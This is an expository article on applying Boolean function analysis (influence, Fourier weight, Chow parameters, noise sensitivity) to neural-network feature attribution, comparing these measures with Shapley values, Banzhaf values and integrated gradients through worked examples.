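# Boolean influence, Chow parameters and noise sensitivity as measures for feature attribution

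## What do influence, Fourier weight and noise sensitivity measure?

Feature attribution means scoring how much each part of a neural network, or of its input, matters to the network's behavior. A feature may be a token (a word or word piece that a language model reads), a patch of an image, a single neuron, or an attention head, which is a unit of a language model that carries information from one position in the text to another. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) motivates the subject with two examples. Doctors want some view of how a model reaches a diagnosis before they rely on it, and attorneys have to make sure that a decision reached with a model's help meets judicial standards. Researchers who study a network's internals use the same kind of score to pick out the few components worth examining closely.

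Attribution methods differ on what it means for a feature to matter, and four definitions are common. A gradient score is the rate at which the output changes for a tiny change in the feature's value. Integrated gradients average that rate along a straight line from a reference value to the actual value, then multiply the average by the difference between the two values. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) gives a version for the internal components of a language model, in which the line runs between two whole inputs and the score is the difference in the component's activation times the mean of the gradients at evenly spaced points along the line. Shapley and Banzhaf values come from game theory, and both start from the marginal contribution, which is the change in output when one feature joins a given set of present features. The Shapley value averages this change over all orders in which the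 features could be added, while the Banzhaf value averages it over all sets of the other features, weighted equally.

Shapley and Banzhaf values require only that each feature can be switched on and off. A network with n such switches is a function on strings of n signs. Engineers and mathematicians have studied these functions for most of a century, in circuits and in voting. Their measures, including influence, Fourier weight, Chow parameters and noise sensitivity, apply to such a network without change.

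### From a network to a function of switches

A mask is a vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ), where xᵢ = +1 if feature i is present and xᵢ = −1 if the experimenter has removed it. The value f(x) is the number the experimenter reads off the network under that mask. The function f is Boolean if it takes only the values +1 and −1, and pseudo-Boolean if it takes real values.

The most direct way to get such an f is to mask parts of one input. *SPEX* (2025), a method for explaining language models through interactions between features, uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. The value of f at the mask with −1 in third place is the model's output when a mask token replaces "never". Six words make 2⁶ = 64 masks, so f is a table of 64 outputs specific to this sentence. The example also hints at why single-word scores can be inadequate, since removing "never" turns praise into a complaint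 only if "fails" remains. The same method works for documents in a prompt or patches of an image. Jin and colleagues mask an input by multiplying it, coordinate by coordinate, by a vector of zeros and ones. The result is a pseudo-Boolean function if the experimenter records the class score, or a Boolean function if they record only whether the predicted class stays the same.

The switches can also sit inside the network. Here xᵢ = −1 means that neuron or attention head i is ablated. The experimenter leaves the input alone and replaces that component's output with zero, its average over some dataset, or its value on another input. Each choice of replacement defines a different f, and two such functions may score the same head differently. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a successor to *SPEX* that aims to need fewer model runs, includes a case study of this kind on model components. Some methods learn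 the mask instead of sampling it. One baseline in *Matryoshka attribution* passes each switch through a sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1, and changes the curve's temperature during training, with a penalty that pushes the scores towards zero. During training those switches take values between on and off, so the definitions below do not directly apply.

A third approach runs the network unmasked on many inputs and records whether each neuron in a layer is active (+1) or silent (−1). This split is natural for neurons with the common ReLU activation, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative. The approach then treats the output of the network, or of a later neuron, as a function f of the activity pattern. This has two drawbacks that masks avoid. The same pattern can accompany different outputs, because it doesn't record how active each neuron is, so f can at best give an average output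 for each pattern. The data also determine how often each pattern occurs, while every formula below assumes that each ±1 value is an independent fair coin flip. The advantage is that the recorded patterns are states that the network actually reaches, whereas a random mask can push it into states it would never reach in use. Unnatural states are also a concern for *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025), which modifies the usual combinatorial procedure so that pseudo-Boolean Fourier analysis works in in-distribution settings. The paper reports intuitive explanations in cases where other methods fail, and describes the work as a starting point that needs further validation.

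### The Fourier expansion

The selector, a three-input function small enough to work by hand, is a useful example from here on. It outputs x₂ if x₁ = +1 and x₃ otherwise, so x₁ is a control input and the other two carry data.

The quantity (1 + x₁)/2 equals 1 when x₁ = +1 and 0 when x₁ = −1, and (1 − x₁)/2 does the reverse. The selector is therefore

f(x) = (1 + x₁)/2 · x₂ + (1 − x₁)/2 · x₃ = ½x₂ + ½x₃ + ½x₁x₂ − ½x₁x₃.

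This polynomial is the selector's Fourier expansion. Every function of n signs, Boolean or pseudo-Boolean, has exactly one expansion of this type:

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) · x^S, with the sum over all 2ⁿ sets S of variables.

Here x^S is the product of the variables in S (1 for the empty set), and the number f̂(S) is the Fourier coefficient of S. O'Donnell's standard textbook, *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2021), proves that the expansion exists by the same method as above. For each mask, the proof takes a product that equals 1 at that mask and 0 at all others, multiplies it by f's value there, and sums the results. Since xᵢ² = 1, no squares remain.

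There is a second way to get at a coefficient, and it is the one that matters for experiments. Draw the mask uniformly at random and write E for the average over such draws. The product x^S · x^T averages to 1 if S and T are the same set and to 0 if they differ, since shared variables cancel and any leftover variable is a fair coin with mean zero. Multiply the expansion by x^S, average, and every term but one vanishes:

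f̂(S) = E[f(x) · x^S].

A Fourier coefficient is the correlation between the output and a product of switches. For the selector and the set {1, 3}, it is the average of the output times x₁x₃. Half the time x₁ = +1 and the output is x₂, so the product is x₂x₃, which averages to zero. The other half x₁ = −1 and the output is x₃, so the product is always −1. The overall average is −½, which matches the coefficient in the expansion.

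The same cancellation, applied to f times itself, gives Parseval's identity:

E[f(x)²] = Σ f̂(S)².

For a Boolean function the left side is 1, so the squared coefficients, one for each set of variables, sum to 1. For the selector, four sets have a squared coefficient of ¼ each. The sum over all sets except the empty one is the variance of f, which measures how much the output varies as the mask varies.

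The Fourier weight at degree k, written Wᵏ, is the sum of f̂(S)² over all sets S of k variables. Weight at degree 1 comes from switches acting separately, weight at degree 2 from pairs acting jointly, and so on. The selector has W¹ = ½ and W² = ½. Faithfulness, or R², is the share of the output's variation over random masks that an explanation predicts. The best explanation that just adds up one score per feature is the degree-0 and degree-1 part of the expansion, and its R² is W¹ divided by the variance. For the selector this is ½, and no method of producing the scores can exceed that. Real networks may be easier to explain. *SPEX* describes the mask functions of deep networks as sparse, meaning that most coefficients are close to zero, and of low degree.

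O'Donnell takes −1 as "true", which reverses the sign of every Fourier coefficient on an odd number of variables relative to the convention here. Jin and colleagues and *ProxySPEX* use conventions with the same effect. *ProxySPEX* therefore lists the Banzhaf value of feature i as −2 times its coefficient, where the convention here gives +2f̂({i}). Squared quantities are the same under either convention.

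### Influence and total influence

Call a switch pivotal at a mask if flipping it, with the others held where they are, changes the output. The influence of variable i on a Boolean function is the probability that i is pivotal at a uniformly random mask:

Infᵢ[f] = Pr[f(x) ≠ f(x with xᵢ flipped)].

Influence in this sense is unrelated to the "influence functions" that researchers use to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. In the selector, x₂ is pivotal exactly when x₁ = +1, and x₃ is pivotal exactly when x₁ = −1. The control x₁ is pivotal when x₂ and x₃ differ. Each of these conditions holds half the time, so all three influences are ½.

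For real-valued outputs, the definition of influence also accounts for how much the output changes. Let Dᵢf be half the difference between f with xᵢ = +1 and f with xᵢ = −1. The influence of xᵢ is the mean of (Dᵢf)². Halving the difference makes this agree with the Boolean definition, since a Boolean output that changes always changes by 2.

To read influence off the Fourier expansion, apply Dᵢ term by term. It behaves like ordinary differentiation: products without xᵢ disappear, and products with xᵢ lose that factor. What remains is a polynomial with coefficients f̂(S) for the sets that contain i, and Parseval's identity turns its mean square into

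Infᵢ[f] = Σ f̂(S)² over all sets S that contain i.

For the selector, D₁f = ½x₂ − ½x₃, so the influence of x₁ is the sum of the squared coefficients, ¼ + ¼ = ½. Influence therefore includes a feature's effect both alone and through interactions with other features, but not the direction of that effect.

With uniform inputs, influence also equals the mutual information, in bits, between the output and variable i once all the other variables are known. Makkeh, Theis and Vicente (2020) restate this result, due to Heckel and colleagues, in *Partial Information Decomposition of Boolean Functions*. Given the other variables, the output determines the value of i when i is pivotal, which provides one bit, and provides no information about i otherwise. In the selector, the output provides half a bit about x₁ on average when x₂ and x₃ are known, but no information about x₁ when they are unknown.

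Total influence, I[f], is the sum over all variables. It is also called average sensitivity, because it equals the average number of pivotal switches at a random mask. The selector has one pivotal switch when x₂ = x₃ (the data input in use) and two when they differ, so the average is 1.5, which matches ½ + ½ + ½. Since the influence formula counts the weight on a set S once for each of its members,

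I[f] = Σ |S| · f̂(S)² = Σ k · Wᵏ.

For the selector this is 1 · ½ + 2 · ½ = 1.5. The total influence of a Boolean function is the average degree of its Fourier weight. It ranges from 0 for a constant to n for the product of all n variables, where every switch is pivotal at every mask. A function that copies one of its inputs has total influence 1, however many inputs it has.

### Chow parameters

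The Chow parameters are the n + 1 coefficients of degree 0 and 1. The degree-0 coefficient f̂(∅) is the average output, and each degree-1 coefficient f̂({i}) = E[f(x) · xᵢ] is the correlation of the output with switch i. For the selector, the average is 0 and the three correlations are 0, ½ and ½.

A degree-1 Chow parameter is the average of Dᵢf, while influence is the average of its square. The Chow parameter therefore keeps the sign, and opposite effects cancel. Moving x₁ from −1 to +1 changes the selector's output by x₂ − x₃, which is +2 as often as −2, so the control input x₁ scores zero even though it is pivotal half the time. Other signed scores have the same limitation.

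For a Boolean function, the size of f̂({i}) never exceeds Infᵢ[f]. O'Donnell shows that the two are equal exactly when switching feature i on never raises the output at some masks and lowers it at others. Otherwise, these increases and decreases partly or fully cancel in f̂({i}), making its size smaller than the influence. In a monotone function, adding features never lowers the output, so the influences equal the degree-1 Chow parameters.

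### Noise stability and noise sensitivity

Influence disturbs one switch and leaves the rest alone. Noise stability disturbs all of them a little. Draw a random mask x, then make a second mask y by going through the switches one at a time: keep xᵢ with probability ρ, and otherwise replace it with a fresh coin flip. The noise stability of f at ρ is

Stab_ρ[f] = E[f(x) · f(y)].

O'Donnell describes an election in which some votes are misrecorded and asks how well the recorded outcome agrees with the true one. The parameter ρ ranges from 1, where there is no noise, to 0, where the two masks are independent.

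To compute it, expand both f(x) and f(y). Each pair xᵢ, yᵢ has an average product of ρ and the pairs are independent, so the product over a set S averages to ρ^|S|, and terms that mix two different sets average to zero. That leaves

Stab_ρ[f] = Σ ρ^|S| · f̂(S)² = Σ ρᵏ · Wᵏ.

Noise multiplies each set's contribution by a factor that decreases exponentially with the size of the set. The selector has weight ½ at degree 1 and ½ at degree 2, so its noise stability is ½ρ + ½ρ².

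For Boolean functions, noise sensitivity expresses the same information as noise stability, but as the probability of a changed output. NS_δ[f] is the probability that the output changes when each switch flips independently with probability δ. Resetting a switch by coin flip restores its old value half the time, so δ corresponds to ρ = 1 − 2δ, and NS_δ[f] = ½ − ½ Stab_{1−2δ}[f]. For the selector, this is 1.5δ − δ², so the output changes 14 per cent of the time when each switch has a 10 per cent chance of flipping. A direct count gives the same total. The control stays put and the data input in use flips with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the control flips instead, the output comes from an unrelated input, which differs half the time, adding 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

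The coefficient 1.5 in that formula is the total influence, and this is no accident. Differentiate the stability formula with respect to ρ:

d/dρ Stab_ρ[f] = Σ |S| · ρ^(|S|−1) · f̂(S)².

At ρ = 1, every power of ρ is 1, so the sum is I[f]. For the selector, the derivative is ½ + ρ, which equals 1.5 at ρ = 1. By the change of variable, the slope of noise sensitivity at δ = 0 is also I[f]. When δ is very small, two flips at once are rare, so the chance that the output changes is about δ times the average number of pivotal switches. For larger δ, the estimate δ · I[f] is an upper bound, since several flips can undo one another. At ρ = 0, the slope of noise stability is W¹, the weight on single switches.

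Noise can also enter the score of an individual feature. O'Donnell defines the ρ-stable influence of i as the noise stability of Dᵢf, which is the sum of ρ^(|S|−1) · f̂(S)² over the sets S containing i. It grows from the squared Chow parameter at ρ = 0 to the full influence at ρ = 1. On the selector it gives ½ρ to the control and ¼ + ¼ρ to each data input. All three inputs therefore have equal influence without noise, but with any noise (ρ < 1) each data input scores higher than the control.

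"Noise sensitive" also has a stricter meaning. Garban and Steif, in *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Percolation*, call a sequence of functions on more and more variables noise sensitive if any fixed amount of noise, however small, makes the outputs before and after the noise asymptotically independent. This definition doesn't apply to a single network, even though a single network has a noise sensitivity at each δ.

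### AND, XOR and majority

Three more small functions make useful comparisons. With +1 as "true", they and the selector come out as follows.

| Function | Fourier expansion | Influences | Total influence | Chow parameters (average; then each input) | Noise stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | ½x₂ + ½x₃ + ½x₁x₂ − ½x₁x₃ | ½, ½, ½ | 1.5 | 0; 0, ½, ½ | ½ρ + ½ρ² |
| AND of two | −½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂ | ½, ½ | 1 | −½; ½, ½ | ¼ + ½ρ + ¼ρ² |
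| XOR of two | −x₁x₂ | 1, 1 | 2 | 0; 0, 0 | ρ² |
| Majority of three | ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃ | ½, ½, ½ | 1.5 | 0; ½, ½, ½ | ¾ρ + ¼ρ³ |

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. It is the extreme case of cancellation, because both switches are pivotal at every mask but all the Chow parameters are zero. AND has a noise stability of ¼ even at ρ = 0, where the two masks are unrelated. Its output is −1 three times out of four, so its outputs on the two masks tend to match. The ¼ is the square of its average output, −½. Any comparison of two models' noise stability should first subtract each model's squared average output.

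A list of influences does not determine how the features combine. The selector and the majority, for example, have the same three influences and the same total influence, so they are equally sensitive to very low noise. But the majority has ¾ of its Fourier weight at degree 1 and the selector has only ½, so additive scores can explain 75 per cent of the majority's variation and 50 per cent of the selector's. Their stability also differs under heavier noise, and at ρ = ½ it is about 0.41 for the majority and 0.375 for the selector.

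### One example or a whole dataset

A function defined by masking one sentence yields scores for that sentence, which can address a question like "Which words drove this answer?" The question "Which heads does the model need for this task?" is about a dataset. There are two ways to compute a score for a dataset. One is to compute a score for each example and average the scores. The other is to average the functions first, so that f(x) is the model's mean output over the dataset under mask x, and compute a single score from the averaged function.

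The Chow parameters and the Banzhaf value are the same whether we average the functions over examples first or compute the measure on each example and then average, because a Fourier coefficient of an average is the average of the coefficients. The order does matter for influence. Suppose a head raises the output on half of the examples and lowers it by the same amount on the other half, so that f is x₁ on the first group and −x₁ on the second. The head's influence is 1 on every example, so the average influence is 1, but the averaged function is zero everywhere, so the head's influence on it is 0. Influence is convex because it is a sum of squared Fourier coefficients, and total influence, the weight at each degree, and noise stability for ρ ≥ 0 are convex for the same reason. Averaging the functions first can therefore lower these four measures but never raise them.

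Recorded activity patterns give a dataset-level function from the start, since it takes many inputs to see more than one pattern.

### Where the concepts came from

The geneticist Lionel Penrose introduced influence in 1946 as a measure of voting power. The lawyer John Banzhaf rediscovered it in 1965, then sued the Nassau County Board in New York after proving that its weighted voting system left some towns with no influence. Political scientists still call it the Banzhaf index, as Garban and Steif note, which makes it easy to confuse with the signed Banzhaf value. The two agree up to a constant factor in ordinary voting rules, where an extra vote never hurts the candidate who gets it, but not necessarily in a neural network.

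The Chow parameters come from early work on circuits. In *On the characterization of threshold functions*, Chow (1961) asked which functions a single threshold device can compute. Such a device adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with a cutoff, like an idealised neuron. Whether it can compute a given function depends only on how many input vectors the function maps to "true" and on the sum of those vectors. These quantities are the Chow parameters, and up to scaling and shifting they are the function's Fourier coefficients of degree 0 and 1.

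Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial introduced influence to computer science in 1985. Three years later, Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Linial used Fourier analysis to prove how small the largest influence can be, and O'Donnell dates the modern field from that paper. Itai Benjamini, Kalai and Oded Schramm were the first to study noise sensitivity explicitly, in 1999, though earlier work by Johan Håstad had used the idea. They had in mind percolation, the physics of connected paths through a random medium. O'Donnell's textbook, first published in 2014, presented all this work in one notation, which Jin and colleagues and *SPEX* have since adopted for neural networks.

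## How do they differ from Shapley values and gradients?

A feature's influence, Banzhaf value and Shapley value are all computed from the same marginal contributions, one for each set of the other features that could be present. They differ in how they average these contributions. Gradients depend instead on how the network behaves when a feature is between on and off, so two networks with identical marginal contributions can have different gradients.

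### Three averages of one list

Adding feature i to a mask changes xᵢ from −1 to +1. Each term f̂(S) · x^S of the Fourier expansion whose set S contains i then changes by 2f̂(S) times the product of the other variables in S, while the remaining terms stay the same. The marginal contribution of i at that mask is the sum of these changes.

The Banzhaf value averages the contributions over all masks equally. Under that average the product of the other variables comes to zero, unless S has no other variables. Only S = {i} survives:

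Banzhafᵢ = 2f̂({i}).

This is twice the degree-1 Chow parameter of the feature.

The Shapley value averages over random orders of arrival. Within such an order, i is equally likely to hold any position among the |S| members of S. If k of the others have arrived before it, the remaining |S| − 1 − k are still absent, and each puts a factor of −1 into the product. As k runs from 0 to |S| − 1 the product alternates in sign and ends on +1. When |S| is even the signs cancel. When |S| is odd one +1 is left over, so the average is 1/|S|. Hence

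Shapleyᵢ = 2 Σ f̂(S)/|S|, over the sets S of odd size that contain i.

Influence halves each marginal contribution and squares it before averaging, so nothing cancels and every set counts:

Infᵢ = Σ f̂(S)², over all sets S that contain i.

*ProxySPEX* lists the same three conversions, but it uses the opposite sign convention, so the factor is −2 in both its Shapley and Banzhaf formulas.

Separating the set {i} from the rest gives

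Infᵢ = f̂({i})² + Σ f̂(S)², over the sets S that contain i and at least one other variable.

Influence is therefore the squared Chow parameter plus all the interaction weight that involves i. This is an instance of the rule that a mean square equals the squared mean plus the variance. Here the squared mean is (Banzhafᵢ/2)², and the interaction weight is the variance of half the marginal contribution across masks. If a feature has the same effect whatever else is present, its interaction weight is zero, and its influence gives the magnitude of its Banzhaf value but not the sign.

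For a Boolean function, a feature's influence is the probability that adding the feature raises the output plus the probability that adding it lowers the output. Half the Banzhaf value is the first probability minus the second, so the two scores together determine both probabilities.

### The selector, parity and the Security Council

The selector outputs x₂ when its control x₁ is +1 and x₃ otherwise. Its only nonzero Fourier coefficients on sets of odd size are the ½ on x₂ and the ½ on x₃, so x₁ has Shapley and Banzhaf values of 0, although its influence is ½. Listing the marginal contributions of x₁ confirms both zeros.

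| Other inputs present | Output without x₁ | Output with x₁ | Marginal contribution | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| x₂ only | −1 | +1 | +2 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| x₃ only | +1 | −1 | −2 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| x₂ and x₃ | +1 | +1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The +2 and the −2 occur at sets of the same size, so they cancel under any weighting that depends only on how many features are present. Game theorists call averages with such weights semivalues. Semivalues include the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the leave-one-out score, which uses only the last row. An instruction in a prompt that tells a model which of two documents to trust could act like this control input. It would determine which document the answer comes from, but its score could still be zero on all three measures.

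Parity, the product of all n variables, behaves like XOR in that every influence is 1 and, for n > 1, every Banzhaf value is 0. Its only nonzero coefficient is on the full set of variables, so each Shapley value is 2/n when n is odd and 0 when n is even. Adding one variable to the product can therefore change every Shapley value from zero to nonzero, or the reverse.

| Function and input | Banzhaf | Shapley | Influence |
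|---|---|---|---|
| Selector, control input | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Selector, either data input | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| AND of two | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Majority of three | 1 | ⅔ | ½ |
| Parity of three | 0 | ⅔ | 1 |
| Parity of four | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Shapley value of ⅔ for each feature in parity of three is also a poor guide to the function. An additive explanation with these values predicts an output of (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3. This is correct when all the features are present or all are absent, but over random masks its R² is −⅓, which is worse than always predicting the average. The best additive explanation takes its weights from the Chow parameters, which are all zero here.

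Influence can miss features that Shapley values detect. The AND of 30 features is +1 only if all 30 are present, and −1 otherwise. Each feature affects the output only when the other 29 are all present, so its influence is 2⁻²⁹, about two in a billion, and no practical number of random masks would reveal it. Its Shapley value is 2/30, or about 0.07, because the feature arrives last in one out of every 30 orders and then raises the output by 2, from −1 to +1.

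Cancellation plays no part in that example because AND is monotone, and in a monotone function the Banzhaf value is exactly twice the influence. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (Rushdi and Rushdi, 2023) analyses another monotone example, the United Nations Security Council. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can block it. A permanent member is decisive at 848 of the 16,384 settings of the other votes and an elected member at 84, a ratio of about ten. The ratio of their Shapley values is about 105.

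Influence and Banzhaf values differ from Shapley values because they weight coalition sizes differently. The Shapley value gives every size the same total weight, so nearly empty and nearly complete inputs count as much as half-complete ones. Influence and Banzhaf values average over uniformly drawn coalitions, nearly all of which contain about half the features. With 100 features, a random mask keeps between 40 and 60 of them about 96 per cent of the time. These values therefore describe how the model behaves when about half its input is missing.

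### Owen's multilinear extension

In 1972 the game theorist Guillermo Owen found a way to treat such scores as gradients. Let each feature j be present independently with probability tⱼ, and let F(t₁, …, tₙ) be the expected output. F matches f when every tⱼ is 0 or 1, and it is called the multilinear extension of f because it is linear in each tⱼ separately. It is the Fourier expansion of f with 2tⱼ − 1 in place of each xⱼ.

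The partial derivative of F with respect to feature i at (t, …, t) is the expected marginal contribution of i when each other feature is included independently with probability t. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) writes this as a sum of i's marginal contributions over all sets of the other features, where a set of size s has weight tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ. At t = ½ all the weights are equal, so the gradient at the centre of the cube gives the Banzhaf values.

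Integrating the slope from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the Shapley value. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) traces the proof to the Beta integral of tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ, which equals s!(n − 1 − s)!/n!, the Shapley weight of a set of size s. The result also follows without calculus. Suppose each feature arrives at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1. If feature i arrives at time t, each of the others is already there with probability t, and the arrival times put the features in a uniformly random order.

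The selector's slope for x₂ is 2t, because x₂ matters only when the control is present. This slope equals 1 at the centre, and its integral is also 1. The slope for the control is zero along the diagonal, because x₂ and x₃ are equally likely to be present and their effects on it cancel.

Influence also depends on the slope of F, but at the corners of the cube. Half the slope along coordinate i at a corner equals the Dᵢf in the definition of influence, so squaring this half-slope and averaging over all 2ⁿ corners gives the influence. The ρ-stable influence is the same average over the corners of a smaller cube with the same centre, shrunk by a factor of √ρ. As ρ falls to zero, these corners approach the centre, so the ρ-stable influence approaches the squared Chow parameter.

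### Networks that agree on every mask

An attribution method that differentiates a network uses the network's own response to partly removed features, such as a word embedding halfway between the word and the mask token. This response can differ from F, because training on complete inputs does nothing to make the two agree.

A single ReLU neuron is enough to show the difference. Consider

g(x) = −1 + 2·ReLU(3x₁ + x₂ − 3).

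At (+1, +1) the ReLU receives 1 and the output is +1. At the other three corners its input is negative and the output is −1. So g computes AND on every mask, and any score computed from masks must be the same for both inputs. Integrated gradients along the straight line from (−1, −1) to (+1, +1) give scores of 1.5 and 0.5, because the neuron is active only on the last eighth of the line, where the slopes are 6 and 2. A neuron with the weights 3 and 1 exchanged computes the same AND but gets 0.5 and 1.5. Subtracting the second neuron from the first gives a network whose output is zero on every mask, yet integrated gradients score its inputs +1 and −1. The plain gradient at the full input has the same problem, with values of 6 and 2 for the first neuron and 2 and 6 for the second.

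None of this breaks the rules that the inventors of integrated gradients set. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* restates two of these rules. Implementation invariance requires equal attributions for two networks whose outputs agree on all inputs. It doesn't apply to the two neurons, because they agree at every corner but not everywhere in between. At (1, ½), the first outputs 0 and the second −1. Sensitivity requires a non-zero score for a feature if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. It doesn't apply to the selector's control, because the input and the baseline differ in all three features.

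If the network's surface were F itself, integrated gradients from "all removed" to "all present" would equal the Shapley values, including the zero for the control. In *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) point out that such single-feature scores alone cannot reveal interactions. They apply the attribution twice to get a score for every pair of features. Each feature's pair scores, including the one with itself, add up to its ordinary score. On the selector's F, the control gets +½ with x₂, −½ with x₃ and 0 with itself, so the pair scores show interactions that cancel in its single score. Influence avoids this cancellation by squaring, but it gives only one number, which does not identify the features the control interacts with.

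*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of 105 works, attributes many disagreements between methods to choices of this kind, such as what replaces a removed feature and which path leads from the baseline to the input. It cites Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

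### What each score guarantees

The best-known guarantee of Shapley values is that they sum to the output with all features present minus the output with all features removed, a property called efficiency or completeness. They also carry a sign and are additive, meaning that a feature's score in f + g is its score in f plus its score in g. The Shapley value is the only attribution that is efficient and additive, treats interchangeable features equally, and gives a feature that always adds the same amount a score of that amount. Dropping efficiency leaves the semivalues, which include the Banzhaf value. Banzhaf values can sum to more or less than the change in output. For the majority of three, they sum to 3, while the output rises by 2.

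Influence does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. It is also not additive, since doubling the output quadruples it. The influences add up to the total influence, which measures sensitivity, so they are not shares of a prediction.

Influence tests whether a feature is relevant. It is the sum of the squares of all coefficients involving the feature, so it is zero only if they are all zero, in which case the feature has no effect at any mask. An irrelevant feature has zero influence and zero Shapley and Banzhaf values, but only zero influence guarantees that a feature is irrelevant. A small influence also limits the error from leaving the feature out, which a small Shapley or Banzhaf value does not.

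A signed value is therefore suited to measuring how much a word added to the score and in which direction, and Shapley values are the right choice if the parts have to sum to the whole. Influence is better for deciding whether an attention head can be ignored, because a signed value of zero may hide two large, opposite effects that cancel.

### Axioms for importance values

Harder, Jantsch and colleagues (2023), in *A Unifying Formal Approach to Importance Values in Boolean Functions*, start from the question of importance instead of the division of a payoff. They require five properties of any importance value for a Boolean function:

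- It lies between 0 and 1.
- It is 0 for a variable that the function ignores.
- It is 1 for a variable that the function simply copies or negates.
- It does not change when someone renames the variables or swaps the "on" and "off" of any of them.
- If a group of variables acts only through a single intermediate result, and that result has more power to make one function true and to make it false than it has in another function, the group's members are at least as important in the first function.

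The last property is the only one that compares importance across functions. In "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄ and x₅)", it requires x₁ and x₂ to rank at least as high as the other three variables. Influence is consistent with this, at 7/16 for each of the first two and 3/16 for each of the rest. For linear threshold functions, the axioms imply that every importance value must rank the variables by the absolute size of their weights.

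Influence satisfies all five properties, but so do some other measures, including a family of "blame" scores that give partial credit to a variable that becomes pivotal only after others flip. Harder and colleagues single out influence using only the second and third properties and one more: the importance of x must be the average of its importance with another variable z fixed on and with z fixed off. These three properties are enough because fixing the other variables one at a time reduces the importance of x to an average over functions of x alone. Each of these functions copies x, negates it or ignores it, which gives x a score of 1, 1 or 0. The average of these scores is the probability that x is pivotal.

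The Shapley value of f itself is not an importance value in this sense, because it is negative for a function that negates its input, which violates the first property. It also depends on which state counts as "on". In the AND of three variables, each variable scores ⅔, but a variable x scores only ⅓ if one of the other two must be absent instead of present. The influence of x is ¼ in both cases, because influence does not depend on this choice. The Shapley value's dependence on it can be useful for feature attribution, since "present" and "removed" are not interchangeable when the aim is to explain the complete input.

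Harder and colleagues keep Shapley and Banzhaf values but change the game to which they apply them. In one version, a set of variables is worth 1 if setting them can force the output to be true whatever values the other variables take, and 0 otherwise. For the selector, any two of the three inputs can do this and no single input can. The game is therefore a majority vote, and the control input gets a Banzhaf value of ½ and a Shapley value of ⅓. Its earlier value of zero thus came from measuring what a feature adds when it is present, rather than what control over the feature would achieve. For monotone functions, a variable's Banzhaf value in this game always equals its influence.

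### The impossibility theorems

Axioms guarantee that a score has certain properties, but not that a user can infer anything from it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) examines whether a user can infer from feature j's attribution score at an input x how the output responds to a modest change in that feature, for instance whether a higher credit score would raise the chance of a loan. The user has to decide between two candidate behaviours near x. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second behaviour when it holds, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the first holds, each for the least favourable model. The main theorem is that if the attribution method is complete and linear, no decision based on the score can bring the sum of sensitivity and specificity above 1, which is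 what a coin flip achieves.

An attribution method is complete if its scores sum to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline distribution. It is linear, in the narrow sense used here, if each feature in a model that is a sum of single-feature functions gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP, the standard software version of Shapley values, and integrated gradients both satisfy these conditions.

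The theorem also assumes that the feature is continuous around x and that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood of interest. The model class must be able to combine any behaviour near x with a piecewise linear function elsewhere, as ReLU networks of moderate size can.

A model that depends only on feature j, through a function g, shows why the theorem holds. Completeness and linearity require the score to be g(xⱼ) minus the average of g over the baseline. If we change g only away from xⱼ, where the baseline has weight, the average changes. The score can therefore take any value while the model's behaviour near xⱼ stays the same.

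Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attribution methods do better on trained networks than in the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used the methods to infer which direction to move a feature and whether the output is sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some tabular tasks, but were also near chance on images. The plain gradient is not complete, and for small enough changes it provably detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature.

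Influence is not complete either, so the theorem does not apply to it. It satisfies the narrow form of linearity, because in a sum of single-feature functions the other terms drop out when feature j flips. But it still has the same problem in practice. If removing a feature means averaging over the baseline, then for the one-feature model above the influence is a quarter of the squared Shapley value, and bending g in the same way can move it to any non-negative number. The Banzhaf value equals the Shapley value for this model, so it has the problem too. Masking gives the model only two states of each feature, the actual one and the removed one, so no score computed from masks can show how the model behaves near the actual value.

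Exact influence is defined over the masks, so it shows directly whether removing a feature ever changes the output. This fits Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to define the task first and then query the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect whether a model depends on a patch of ten pixels, with over 90 per cent sensitivity and no false alarms, provided the model's output cannot change faster than its input.

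SHAP meets both requirements in the theorem, but little follows from meeting them. Switching to another method that satisfies the usual axioms does not help much, since *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that these axioms tend to produce similar attributions. Sarpong and Commey make a different claim when they summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

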